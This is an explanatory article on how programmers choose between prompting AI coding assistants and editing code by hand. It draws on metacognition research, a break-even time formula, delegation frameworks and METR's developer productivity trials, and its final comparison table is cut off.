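# Choosing between prompting an AI coding assistant and editing code by hand

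## Prompting, editing by hand and the judgement between them

An AI coding assistant writes or changes software using a large language model, a system that has learned patterns from large amounts of text and code. A programmer using one can prompt it, which means describing the wanted change in ordinary language so that the model writes or alters the code, or can edit the code by hand. Most users do both and have to keep choosing between them, often within seconds and with no agreed rule. The choice depends on how well they think the model would do the particular job, how well they think they would do it themselves, and whether they expect to notice a wrong result. Psychologists study judgements of this kind as metacognition, people's monitoring and control of their own thinking. In recent years, researchers in human-computer interaction have applied that work to generative AI, systems that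 produce text, images and code on request.

### Four ways to change a program

To edit code by hand, a programmer opens a file, finds the relevant lines, types new ones, runs the program and checks the result. This can be slow, but the programmer has to think through every line and so ends up knowing how the code works.

Inline suggestions are the closest to editing by hand. As the programmer types, the assistant predicts the next words or lines and shows them at the cursor, and the programmer accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. The first release of GitHub Copilot, in 2021, offered only inline suggestions. According to *Programming by Chat* (2026), early systems like this worked within a single file or a short stretch of code and could not run anything. GitHub has since added suggestions that predict where the programmer will edit next.

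With a chat assistant, the programmer writes a question or request and reads a reply, which may contain code to copy or apply. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) distinguishes two forms of chat by how much code the assistant uses as context. A chat in a separate window can use a whole file or several files, while an in-line chat opens inside the source file and uses only the surrounding lines.

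A coding agent, the most autonomous kind of AI coding assistant, plans, edits several files, runs commands and tests, and continues until it judges the task done. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to one widely used agent, describes a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. When asked to fix failing tests, the agent runs them, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. The programmer can interrupt at any point.

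An agent's autonomy is how much it may do before a person looks or approves, and the programmer can set it. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent proposes changes without editing the source files. In manual mode, it asks before every file edit and shell command. In another mode, it edits files freely but asks before running most commands. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones, so the agent asks the programmer far less often. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, so the agent has considerable autonomy unless the programmer changes the setting.

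Agents have spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a large 2025 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using them, and an April 2026 follow-up in which 59% did. Because the second survey was smaller, the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

According to *Agentic Education* (2026), the developer stays in control when using completion and chat but becomes a reviewer when using an agent. The paper also notes that the product categories are merging, since Copilot now has an agent mode and the chat-based editor Cursor has become an agent too. The four ways of working are therefore often available in one window, so choosing a product no longer settles how to make a given change.

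### The invoice page and its two points of decision

Suppose a company's web application has a page that lists a customer's invoices, and customers have asked for a button that downloads the list as a spreadsheet. The developer who gets the job knows the page well and knows little about spreadsheet files. (The example is invented.)

Several parts of this seemingly small job are easy to get wrong. Someone has to decide whether the file should hold the invoices now on the screen or all of the customer's invoices. The simplest spreadsheet format is a text file with commas between the columns, so a company name that contains a comma will break its row unless the code puts the name in quotation marks. When a spreadsheet program opens such a file, it will usually turn invoice number 00417 into 417, and it may treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, which an attacker could exploit.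 The server also has to check that the person who clicks the button is allowed to see those invoices.

The developer makes the first decision before work starts. She could write the whole feature by hand, with or without inline suggestions. She could ask a chat assistant for the part she does not know, the file format, and write the button and the permission check herself. Or she could type one sentence to an agent and let it do everything.

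The second decision comes each time the assistant returns output. Say she chose the agent, and it returns a diff (a display of the lines a change added, removed or altered) covering four files. She can accept it, prompt again or fix the code herself. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for supervising agents, has names for these activities. "Review" is evaluating the work against the developer's goals before accepting it. "Teach" is giving new information or direction so that the AI's next attempt goes differently. "Manual Fix" is correcting, completing or replacing the work oneself.

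This second decision can recur many times in one task. With inline suggestions it comes every few seconds and concerns a line or two. With an agent it may come only a few times in an afternoon, but it covers far more code each time. Agents also require a similar decision during a run, when they ask permission for an action such as running a command. Wu and colleagues point out that such actions can have effects that never appear in the finished code, so a developer who reads only the diff will miss them.

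Developers' approaches to the second decision range from control-preserving review to vibe coding. In control-preserving review, developers check an agent's work so that they still understand the code and decide what goes into it. In vibe coding, they build software by prompting and accept the results with little or no reading of the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025.

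### Metacognition and what generative AI demands of it

Metacognition has two parts, monitoring and control. Monitoring is keeping track of one's own thinking, including what one knows and how sure one is, and control is using that assessment to decide what to do next. The developer is monitoring when she notices that she doesn't know how spreadsheet programs treat dates, and exercising control when she decides to look it up before going further. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) treats the question of how much work to hand to an outside aid as a control decision that depends on how people assess their own understanding and need for help. On that view, both decisions in the invoice example are metacognitive, even if they look technical.

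Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues (2024) give the most influential account of how this applies to generative AI in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, which won a best-paper award at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They argue that generative AI raises metacognitive demand, meaning how much monitoring and control a task requires. They compare using it to managing a team. A manager has to know the goal, divide it into tasks that other people can act on, judge the results, and decide whether to delegate at all. People who use generative AI take on much of the same work, often without noticing.

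Prompting requires judgement from the start. If the developer writes the export by hand, she has to decide which invoices to include when she reaches the line that fetches them. If she prompts, she has to think of that question beforehand, or the generated code will settle it without her. She also has to decide whether to ask for the whole feature at once or for the button, the file and the permission check in turn. When the result disappoints, she has to work out why. Her request may have been vague, or the model may be bad at this kind of task. These problems call for different next steps, and she can't tell from the screen which one she has.

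To judge the output, the developer needs an accurate sense of her own ability to evaluate it. The returned code is tidy and well named, and it runs, but she has to ask whether she would recognise a mistake in it, which is harder than asking whether she can see one. She knows the page, so her feeling that the code for it looks right is some evidence that it is. The same feeling about the file format is very weak evidence, because a developer who has never heard of the leading-zero problem will not notice it.

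The developer also has to decide whether and how to automate part of the work, a decision that Tankelevitch and colleagues call automation strategy. For this she needs a fair idea of how long the export would take by hand, how long it would take with the model, including the checking, and how the choice will affect the rest of her work. She also needs the flexibility to change course. After a third failed prompt about date formats, she could either keep prompting the agent or take over by hand, but many people continue with whatever they were already doing.

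Good programmers working by hand also clarify goals, split up tasks and doubt their own code, so the claim of Tankelevitch and colleagues is best read as one about degree. Part of the reason to expect prompting to require more of this is the nature of the systems. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) distinguishes them from older aids such as navigation apps because they accept almost any request, suit a very wide range of tasks and produce probabilistic output. A developer who learns once that a calculator adds correctly can stop checking it, but a good export function from a model last week is much weaker evidence that this week's will be good.

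The 2024 work is a framework based on earlier research in psychology and cognitive science and on other people's user studies of generative AI. It includes no new experiment. It gives good reason to think that the demands exist and is a useful guide to where to look for them, but it does not estimate their size or compare programmers with and without an assistant.

Members of the same group have since tested parts of the framework. Colombatto and colleagues asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and let them request AI advice. Requests were associated with higher confidence in the AI and lower self-confidence, as the framework suggests. But the researchers gave everyone the same prepared prompt, so the study did not test how hard prompting is, and planning a camping trip differs from writing code. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create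 Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, found in a randomised experiment with 297 workers that on-screen support for stating goals and breaking down tasks improved their AI-assisted writing. That fits the claim that people find these steps hard to do unaided. Kewenig and colleagues also argue that agents increase these demands, because a long autonomous run leaves fewer chances to intervene and makes more depend on the first instruction. This seems plausible for code, and a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues provides some support. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), though the survey figure does not show how many of those misunderstandings began with an unclear prompt.

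Tankelevitch and colleagues distinguish metacognitive demand from cognitive load, the total mental effort a task takes. Metacognitive demand is one part of that load, and the other parts can rise without it. If the developer has already settled on fourteen columns, their order and the date format, typing them all into a prompt adds load because she has to remember the list and keep her place in it. But she has little to monitor, since she has no doubt about what she wants or how sure she is. The prompt "Add a spreadsheet download to the invoice page" takes almost no effort to write, but judging whether it says enough is nearly all metacognitive. A tool that saves typing may therefore leave the harder part of the work unchanged, or add to it by returning more code to judge.

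Some writers say "metacognitive load" instead. In *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction*, Fan, Yan and colleagues (2026) credit Valcke with a version of that idea, in which the effort of monitoring and control is part of the useful load that goes into learning.

### Relying too much or too little

Prompting is a form of cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work of a task. Fan and colleagues summarise an older model by the psychologists Risko and Gilbert of how people decide whether to offload. A person starts from her beliefs about the aid and her experience with it ("the assistant wrote a decent export last time"), weighs her own ability against the aid's for the task, picks a strategy, and then uses the result to adjust her next judgement. Of the three remaining terms, two describe ways this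 cycle can go wrong, and the third describes how accurate its judgements are.

People over-rely on a model when they use or accept its work but would have served their goal better by doing or checking it themselves. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole despite having the expertise to act differently. They distinguish over-reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, doing by hand what the model would have done well enough with less effort. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute it to overestimating one's own abilities, distrust after past errors, and general discomfort with automation.

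Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they, or the model, turn out to be right. If the developer feels 90% sure of each of ten pieces of code and seven of them work, she is overconfident by twenty percentage points. She can be well calibrated about the model but not about herself, or the reverse. Good calibration also does not guarantee that she will rely on the model appropriately. She may know that the model gets date formats wrong one time in five and accept the code anyway because it is late.

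Researchers often work with narrower definitions that are easier to measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. They describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and they found that the field's measures remain fragmented. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) explains that no acceptance rate counts as normal, so researchers choose among several benchmarks.

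Tests of excessive reliance can give different results for the same person. Suppose the assistant makes ten suggestions while the developer builds the export, eight of them correct, and she accepts all eight correct ones and one of the two wrong ones. By one common test, she relies on the assistant too much, because her acceptance rate of 90% exceeds its accuracy of 80%. By another test, reliance is excessive when people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. She passes that test because she accepted half of the wrong ones and all of the right ones. A third test also requires knowing what she would have written without help, which nobody records in ordinary work.

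### Too much for what?

All of these scores are based on the assumption that the person wants only correct answers, but developers have other goals too. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they sometimes worked without an agent, 59% said doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 51% said they wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill. Even an agent that produced perfect code would have been the wrong choice for those who wanted to learn or practise.

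Experiments show that whether offloading is a good strategy depends on whether the aim is to do a task or to remember its content. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, had students copy arrangements of twelve pictures from one window on a tablet to another, with only one window visible at a time. Students who looked back often were offloading, because they had less to memorise. Half of the students had to wait two seconds for each look. They looked back less and did worse at the copying than the other half, but did better on a surprise memory test.

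In a later experiment in the same series, however, the researchers forced some students to offload as much as possible but told them that a memory test was coming, and those students almost completely made up the loss. Having the goal of remembering changed the effect of offloading in that condition. But when students who knew about the test could choose how much to offload, those who offloaded more still tended to remember less. The experiment used pictures on a tablet, which are very different from source code, so the result transfers to programming only as a principle.

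In the invoice page example, the developer might give the whole feature to an agent, download one file, see that it opens, and accept the change. If the code is for a demonstration tomorrow and will then be thrown away, that is about the right amount of reliance on the model. Fan and colleagues also allow that offloading low-stakes, one-off work can be a sensible use of limited attention. If accountants will use the file to prepare tax returns, delegating the writing may still be fine, but one download is far too little checking. If she will maintain the page for the next two years, she has a reason to read the diff closely even when every line is correct, because she will need to understand it when something nearby breaks. And if she took the job to learn how file exports work, even a careful reading may teach her less than writing a bad first version by hand.

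The word "over-reliance" applies to only some of these four cases, although her behaviour is identical in all of them. The goals can also conflict within a single task, and different people may hold them. A manager may want the button by Friday while a junior developer wants to learn how to build one.

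## Deciding before starting whether to hand over a task

Developers who use coding agents still do some jobs without them. Among those Wu and colleagues surveyed, 59% cited speed as a reason, 51% cited the wish to understand or practise, and 38% said that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the work. A developer can roughly estimate speed and the effort of correction, but the wish to understand or practise is harder to quantify.

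The survey ran for five weeks in August and September 2026. Wu and colleagues recruited people through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays volunteers to take part in research. They received 583 submissions and kept about a third. They excluded people who failed attention checks or answered twice, along with five respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. The largest group they excluded was 251 social-media responses that took under 13 minutes, on a questionnaire designed for 20 to 30. The remaining respondents had used agents for a median of a year, and half used them daily.

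The sample included only current users, so it left out developers who gave up on agents and would probably have had more to say about working without them. The percentages count people, not tasks, so a developer who works by hand once a month because it is quicker counts the same as one who does so every hour. Speed was also the most common reason for using agents (80%), so people choose either method for speed, depending on the job.

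### Which tasks developers hand over

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, looked more closely at the tasks. Between August and October 2025 they watched 13 developers each work with agents for 45 minutes on tasks of their own choosing, then interviewed them. They also emailed a survey to 4,141 people who had contributed to, bookmarked or copied AI-related projects on GitHub. About 6% replied, and the researchers analysed 99 responses. All participants had at least three years of professional experience.

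Open questions in the survey invited people to name tasks they preferred to do with an agent and tasks they preferred to do without. The researchers sorted the answers into kinds of task and counted how many respondents described each kind as suitable or unsuitable for agents. Some of the counts:

| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small, simple or straightforward tasks | 33 | 1 |
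| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Security-critical code | 2 | 5 |

These counts are opinions, so 33 to 1 does not mean that agents succeed 97% of the time. The pattern may also be partly circular, since a task tends to look simple after an agent has got it right first time. But the researchers deliberately recruited people who were keen on AI, which makes the "unsuitable" counts more persuasive than they would be from sceptics. A large job can also be easy. One of the 13 observed developers had used agents to move a project to React, a library for building web pages, in three days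 instead of an estimated two weeks. Huang and colleagues suspect this worked because React is very common and earlier code gave the agent a pattern to follow.

The spreadsheet download for the invoice page falls into several of these rows. The button and the code that writes the spreadsheet are simple and repetitive, the choice of which invoices to include is business logic, and the permission check is security-critical. A developer who followed the respondents would hand over the button and the spreadsheet code, decide herself which invoices to include, and either write the permission check by hand or watch the assistant closely as it wrote it.

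Some evidence also comes from observing what people do, rather than from what they report. *How customization supports developer engagement* (Fraser, Deng and Thai, 2025) describes an eye-tracking study at UC Berkeley in which student developers with one to five years of experience did two short Python tasks in an editor with an AI assistant. One task used an unfamiliar library, and the other required them to interpret a cryptic function. The students spent nearly 19% of their visual attention on the AI chat during mechanical work such as installing packages, but less than 1% during interpretive work. During interpretive work they ignored even accurate suggestions that would have saved them time, often because they wanted to keep control and understand the code. Neither published account of the study gives the number of participants, and with only two tasks, the gap may also partly reflect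 the particular library or function. Still, the gap is wide and consistent with the answers Huang and colleagues collected.

The professionals mostly hand over the easy work, but some learners keep it because they want to stay able to do it. *The new AI literacy* (Harlan and Fadden, 2026) reports interviews with Berkeley students, one of whom still writes the code for basic sensors herself and uses AI for complicated sensors whose functions she doesn't know. Another had gone back to writing simple loops by hand.

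### A break-even rule

Where the goal is only to finish sooner, the choice comes down to comparing two expected times. Let H be the number of minutes the task takes by hand. Handing it over costs s minutes to specify the change, w minutes of waiting that the developer can't use for anything else, and r minutes to review the result. With probability p the result is good enough to keep. Otherwise, in the simplest version, she throws it away and does the job by hand, which costs H on top of what she has already spent. The expected time with the model is therefore

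s + w + r + (1 − p)H

and handing over saves time on average when this is less than H. Subtracting H from both sides and rearranging gives

p > (s + w + r) / H

So the model's chance of success has to exceed the overhead as a share of the time by hand.

Suppose the developer wants to change the label on the download button. (The minutes here and below are invented.) She knows the file, so the edit takes her 2 minutes. Writing the prompt, waiting and reading the diff take 2.5. Prompting would save time only if the model's success rate exceeded a threshold of 2.5/2, or 125%, which is impossible, so she should make the edit herself. A colleague who had never seen the code might need 15 minutes to find the label. His threshold is 17%, so he should prompt.

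Suppose she needs the export function and its tests, which would take her 40 minutes to write. She spends 5 minutes on the prompt, 2 waiting and 7 reviewing, so the overhead is 14 minutes and the threshold is 14/40, or 35%. If the model succeeds 80% of the time, handing over takes an expected 14 minutes plus a fifth of 40, or 22 minutes, which saves her 18. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the expected time is 42 minutes, slightly longer than doing the work herself. She doesn't need a precise estimate of p, only a fair idea that it is well above 35%. Short jobs leave much less room for error, and *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks.

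A developer may instead keep prompting until the result is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, she needs 1/p attempts on average, and the expected time is (s + w + r)/p, which is below H under the same condition as before. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic model of how firms divide work between people and AI, uses this formula for the cost of a step that AI performs and a person verifies. For the export, with p at 80%, it gives 17.5 minutes. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a failed first attempt is usually a sign that p was lower than she thought.

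The same model also helps decide how much to ask for at once. If a developer lets the AI complete several steps and checks only the last output, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose the invoice feature has three steps, each taking 6 minutes of her time per attempt if she requests it separately, while one request for all three takes 8. If the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, the single request succeeds 73% of the time and takes 11 minutes on average, against 20 for the separate ones. At 60% per step, it succeeds only 22% of the time and takes 37 minutes, against 30. This arithmetic assumes that the final check exposes mistakes in the earlier steps. Seeing that a file downloads and opens correctly, for example, doesn't show whether the permission check works.

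One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, an essay by a business-school professor, applies a version of the rule to office work in general. It uses the same inputs, which it calls "human baseline time", "probability of success" and "AI process time". Its example is a seven-hour task on which the AI succeeds 72% of the time and an expert needs an hour to evaluate the result. The essay puts the average saving at three hours. The formula gives four hours if evaluation is the only overhead, so the three-hour estimate allows about another hour for prompting and waiting.

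The numbers in that case come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and from later results on it. The researchers calculated savings for an expert who samples an answer from the model, reviews it, tries again if it is poor and eventually does the work unaided. They did not observe these savings or study how experts decide what to delegate, so the essay goes too far in treating the benchmark as proof that the equation works.

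The measured speedup is much smaller when it includes the time spent reviewing and redoing work. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) compares two OpenAI figures. The company's announcement described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but OpenAI's paper put the speedup for GPT-5 at between 1.12 and 1.39 times when an expert reviewed each output and redid the failures. Lijo also points out that even a model that never fails can't speed a job up by more than H divided by the overhead, which for the export is 40/14, or just under three times.

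A handover can also take up time after the job is finished. If the developer keeps the model's version of the export, she may have to learn how it works later, when something nearby breaks. She would already have known this if she had written it herself. Suppose the learning takes 10 minutes on average. Adding that to the overhead of every handover raises the threshold from 35% to 24/40, or 60%. This is a little too high, because when the model fails she writes the code herself and learns it anyway. If she counts the 10 minutes only when she keeps the model's code, the threshold is 14/30, or 47%. A model with an even chance of success is therefore worth using by the second calculation but not by the first.

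### What the rule leaves out

The most serious omission is errors that get past review. Under the rule, a result counts as a success if the developer accepts it, even if it contains a bug she didn't notice. This makes careless reviewing look efficient. Suppose she cuts her review of the export from 7 minutes to 1. The overhead drops to 8 minutes and the threshold to 20%, and her estimate of p rises because she rejects fewer results. These changes all make handing over the task look like a better choice, even though the code is worse.

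Lijo proposes measuring how many more defects reach the user with the tool than without it, as well as the time saved. Dividing the time saved per task by the extra defects per task gives the break-even defect cost, which is how much damage a defect must do, measured in time, to cancel out the savings. At an 80% success rate, handing over the export saves 18 minutes. If handing over jobs like it lets through two more defects per hundred jobs, the break-even cost is 18/0.02 = 900 minutes, or 15 hours. If a comma in a company name breaks one row and a customer complains, the developer can fix it in half an hour, far below that threshold. An export that shows one customer another customer's invoices could easily do more than 15 hours' worth of damage. So the same time estimates can support handing over the file format but writing the permission check by hand.

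A developer rarely has figures for the extra defects in her own work, so she usually has to guess. Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer trusts the source too much, in a small experiment where an AI model checked AI-written briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs. When told the true error rate, it let none through. The experiment used one model and no people, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be in a programmer.

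*Queue & AI* (2026) models a team as a queue of tasks competing for limited human attention, in which an error that slips through review can return to the same people as a correction, complaint or repair. Waiting time in such a queue depends on both the average length of the tasks and how much their lengths vary, and it rises steeply as the team nears capacity. A team could therefore shorten most of its tasks and still take longer to get through them.

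The rule also assumes that a failed attempt is useless, though it often leaves something the developer can use. If she can finish the model's broken export in 30 minutes instead of starting again, the threshold falls from 35% to 13%. If the broken version misleads her and the job then takes 50 minutes, the threshold rises to 48%. The rule also leaves out money, which matters to most people. Only 9% of the respondents to Wu and colleagues said that cost and usage limits did not affect how they used agents.

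A reader commenting on the One Useful Thing essay objects to treating repeated rounds of delegation as mere inefficiency, because explaining an idea often leads people to rethink it. The objection is fair when a job's goal is still vague, though not for the button label, where there is nothing to rethink. If writing the prompt makes the developer realise that accountants will want cancelled invoices in the file, those 5 minutes were part of the work, and she would have had to find this out anyway, perhaps later and with more effort.

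### Two published frameworks

*How Software Engineers Engage with AI* (Garousi, Jafarov and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general guide to the choice, based on practitioners' reports and on shadowing engineers at three companies in Türkiye and Azerbaijan. It charts the expected quality of the AI's output against the effort saved. When both are high, it recommends accepting the output with little or no revision. When both are low, it recommends discarding the output and working by hand. If the output saves a lot of effort but is poor, the developer should inspect it thoroughly before accepting it, or reject it. If the output is good but saves little effort, she should judge case by case.

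The chart's one advantage over the break-even rule is that it separates quality from time. A plausible set of tests that checks nothing useful falls in the low-quality, high-savings quadrant, which Garousi and colleagues label tempting but risky. The chart is much less helpful before a task starts. Its examples concern output that already exists, and a task can change quadrants quickly. In one example, an engineer asked ChatGPT for a complicated database query and got a broken one, then added details of the database to the prompt and got a good one, moving from the worst quadrant to the best in two attempts. To use the chart in advance, the developer has to predict quality and savings, which are the same estimates the break-even rule needs. The axes also interact, because poor output needs thorough inspection, which uses up the effort it saved. For good output with small savings, where the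 choice is closest, the advice amounts to using her judgement.

*SCAN* (Tsim and Gutoreva, 2026) sorts tasks into four zones according to what the person knows and what generative AI can do. It builds on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's distinction between what a learner can do alone, what she can do with help, and what she can't do even with help. Substitute tasks are beyond the person but not beyond the AI, and they carry the highest risk because she can't judge the result. Complement tasks are ones she could do and check herself, so she can choose to delegate them. In Aid tasks, she understands part of the work, and the AI supplies what she lacks while she learns. Non-negotiable tasks need another person, such as a mentor or someone accountable for the decision.

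For the invoice page, the button is a Complement task. The file format is probably Aid, since the developer can program but knows little about spreadsheets. If the company has never decided whether customers may download cancelled invoices, a colleague needs to settle that, which makes it Non-negotiable. The classification is useful, particularly its warning about Substitute tasks, where delegating feels efficient but the person is least able to catch a mistake. Tsim and Gutoreva also give weight to learning, which the break-even rule can include only awkwardly, as an extra downside.

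But SCAN has no zone for doing a task alone by hand. It puts that choice under Complement, with no criterion for when to delegate. A two-minute label change and a 40-minute report page that a developer has built a dozen times get the same classification, although the break-even rule may well give opposite answers for them. The classification also depends on the person knowing what she doesn't know. A developer who has never heard that spreadsheet programs strip leading zeros may put the file format under Complement and feel able to check it. Tsim and Gutoreva acknowledge that novices may lack the self-knowledge the method requires, and that it does not suit work under time pressure or in fast-changing conditions. For those cases they suggest using it to reflect afterwards.

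So far no one has shown that either framework improves people's choices. Garousi and colleagues leave validation to future work, and Tsim and Gutoreva present a conceptual proposal with suggestions for how to assess it. The break-even rule's arithmetic is sound, but people have to guess the numbers that go into it, and it is also unknown whether developers who use the rule choose better than those who don't. Researchers could test a framework fairly simply by giving it to half of a group of developers, setting everyone the same mixture of jobs, and comparing the two halves' total time and the defects found in an independent check.

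### Why no criterion has settled

Developers differ in how much autonomy they give AI agents for the same kind of work, which suggests that there is no accepted rule about what to delegate. Wu and colleagues asked respondents to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in each of 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%. Respondents gave agents high autonomy most often in testing (53%), though 12% supervised them closely there. They gave it least often in planning (34%), though 13% let agents plan independently.

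These figures come from a question about how closely people supervise agents, which comes after the decision to delegate. About 70% of the variation comes from neither source, and some of it may come from developers supervising some of their own activities much more closely than others. "Testing" also covers both a one-line check and the tests for a payment system, so the activity's name may not reflect the features that matter most, such as size, clarity and how much harm a mistake could do. The result is good evidence against a rule like "delegate tests, plan by hand", but it doesn't show that developers ignore the task in front of them.

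Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice than the stakes of each task, and that agents may reinforce this, since many set permissions for a whole session or project. They cite an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers, in which people said they would give AI less autonomy where they were responsible for the outcome. Some of the variation is reasonable. The developer who knows where the label is and the colleague who doesn't should make different choices, and so should someone who wants the feature finished and someone who wants to learn how to build it.

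Measurements haven't settled which tasks to hand over either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, with early-2025 AI tools allowed on a random selection. Such a trial can estimate AI's average effect, but choosing tasks requires knowing its effect on particular ones. Each task was done only once, with AI or without, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo reanalysed the public data and found them consistent with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

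The models keep improving. Huang and colleagues thought that better tools might change which tasks suit agents, and one of their respondents had already noticed that jobs needed much less breaking down than a few months before. Their counts are now more than a year old, and the ranking of tasks by suitability will probably hold up better than any cutoff between suitable and unsuitable. They also knew of no rigorously developed best practices for coding agents, and noted that the habits they recorded might not be the best ones.

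### The case that editing by hand is finished

Some developers think the question is becoming obsolete. One respondent to Huang and colleagues, with 20 years of experience, vowed never to go back to coding by hand. The break-even rule is a good argument for this view, because the chance of success keeps rising and the overhead keeps shrinking, while the time by hand stays the same. Waiting takes up almost no time if an agent runs in the background while the developer does something else. Another commenter beneath the One Useful Thing essay points out that an agent can interview the user to draw out the specification and can do the first evaluation of its own work. If the overhead falls to one minute, even the two-minute label change is worth handing over to a model that succeeds more than half the time. Learning need not be an exception either, since the Berkeley students whom Harlan and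 Fadden describe used AI as a tutor.

Much of this is right, and editing by hand will probably account for a falling share of changes. Review time is the part least likely to shrink on its own. In Lijo's model of checking, a worker with an accurate view of a better model checks less and lets through the same share of defects, until the model is so reliable that checking no longer saves time. If a defect takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, but ten hours to put right if it escapes, checking saves time until the model's error rate falls below 0.85%. To establish that with 95% confidence, someone would have to audit 352 outputs of the same kind in a row and find nothing wrong. Few developers have done that for spreadsheet exports. But this is an argument for reading the code, which a developer can do without editing it by hand.

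There are two main reasons to edit by hand: describing a small change in familiar code takes as long as making it, and people may have goals besides speed, such as practice. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the respondents used agents every day, and a majority still sometimes worked without one because they expected to be faster. They may have been wrong about the speed. The wish to practise is a stronger reason, because better models don't reduce it. Some of the students who treated AI as a tutor still wrote code themselves. One described asking it where to begin on a lab exercise, then writing the code unaided and asking the AI to correct it.

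Practice may also matter for reviewing the code an assistant writes. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed of industrial automation in 1983 that people become less practised at catching failures as failures become rarer. If that holds for software, some of the hours a developer spends writing code by hand may be useful only later, when she has to find a mistake in code she didn't write.

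## Estimating how well the model and you will do

To apply the break-even rule for handing over a task, the developer has to guess the model's chance of success and how long the job would take by hand. The best evidence on how good such guesses are comes from METR's randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools. Current models are far better, so the trial is out of date as a measurement of what AI can do. But METR (2026) knows of no other study that compares developers' own estimates with experimental results for the same people on the same measure.

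### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real jobs from the project, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use generative AI for each job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, and most chose the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it was not, they could still use search engines. The developers recorded their screens, sent the finished work through the project's normal review,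 and reported how long they had spent, including time on changes that reviewers asked for. The 246 jobs took two hours each on average.

The developers took 19% longer on jobs when they could use AI. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

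The developers' later belief is more worrying than their forecasts. The forecasts were 43 percentage points off, and after about 15 jobs each, roughly half of them with AI, the developers were still 39 points off. A developer has little chance to correct such a belief in ordinary work, because she does each job only one way.

The developers could also decline to use AI on any job where they had permission. If they had used it only when it saved time, having permission could not have slowed them down on average. So if the slowdown was real, they sometimes used AI when working by hand would have been faster. They may have had other reasons for using it, such as finding the work less tiring or feeling that they were expected to use it in a study of AI tools.

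The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even at 2%, the developers' belief in a 20% saving would have been 22 points off. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, against six and no clear answer on the other ten. They couldn't completely rule out that the experiment itself had contributed.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a repeat of the trial could find anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase if AI's effect varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how much AI helped other programmers in 2025. It is stronger evidence that a group of experts can misjudge their own speed, though another group might misjudge it by a different amount.

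### The second trial and the missing tasks

In August 2025, METR began a new trial with newer tools and lower pay ($50 an hour). The 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues wrote in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results had become an unreliable guide to AI's effect and that they would redesign the experiment.

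| Developers | Tools | Change in time when AI was available | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, returning | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
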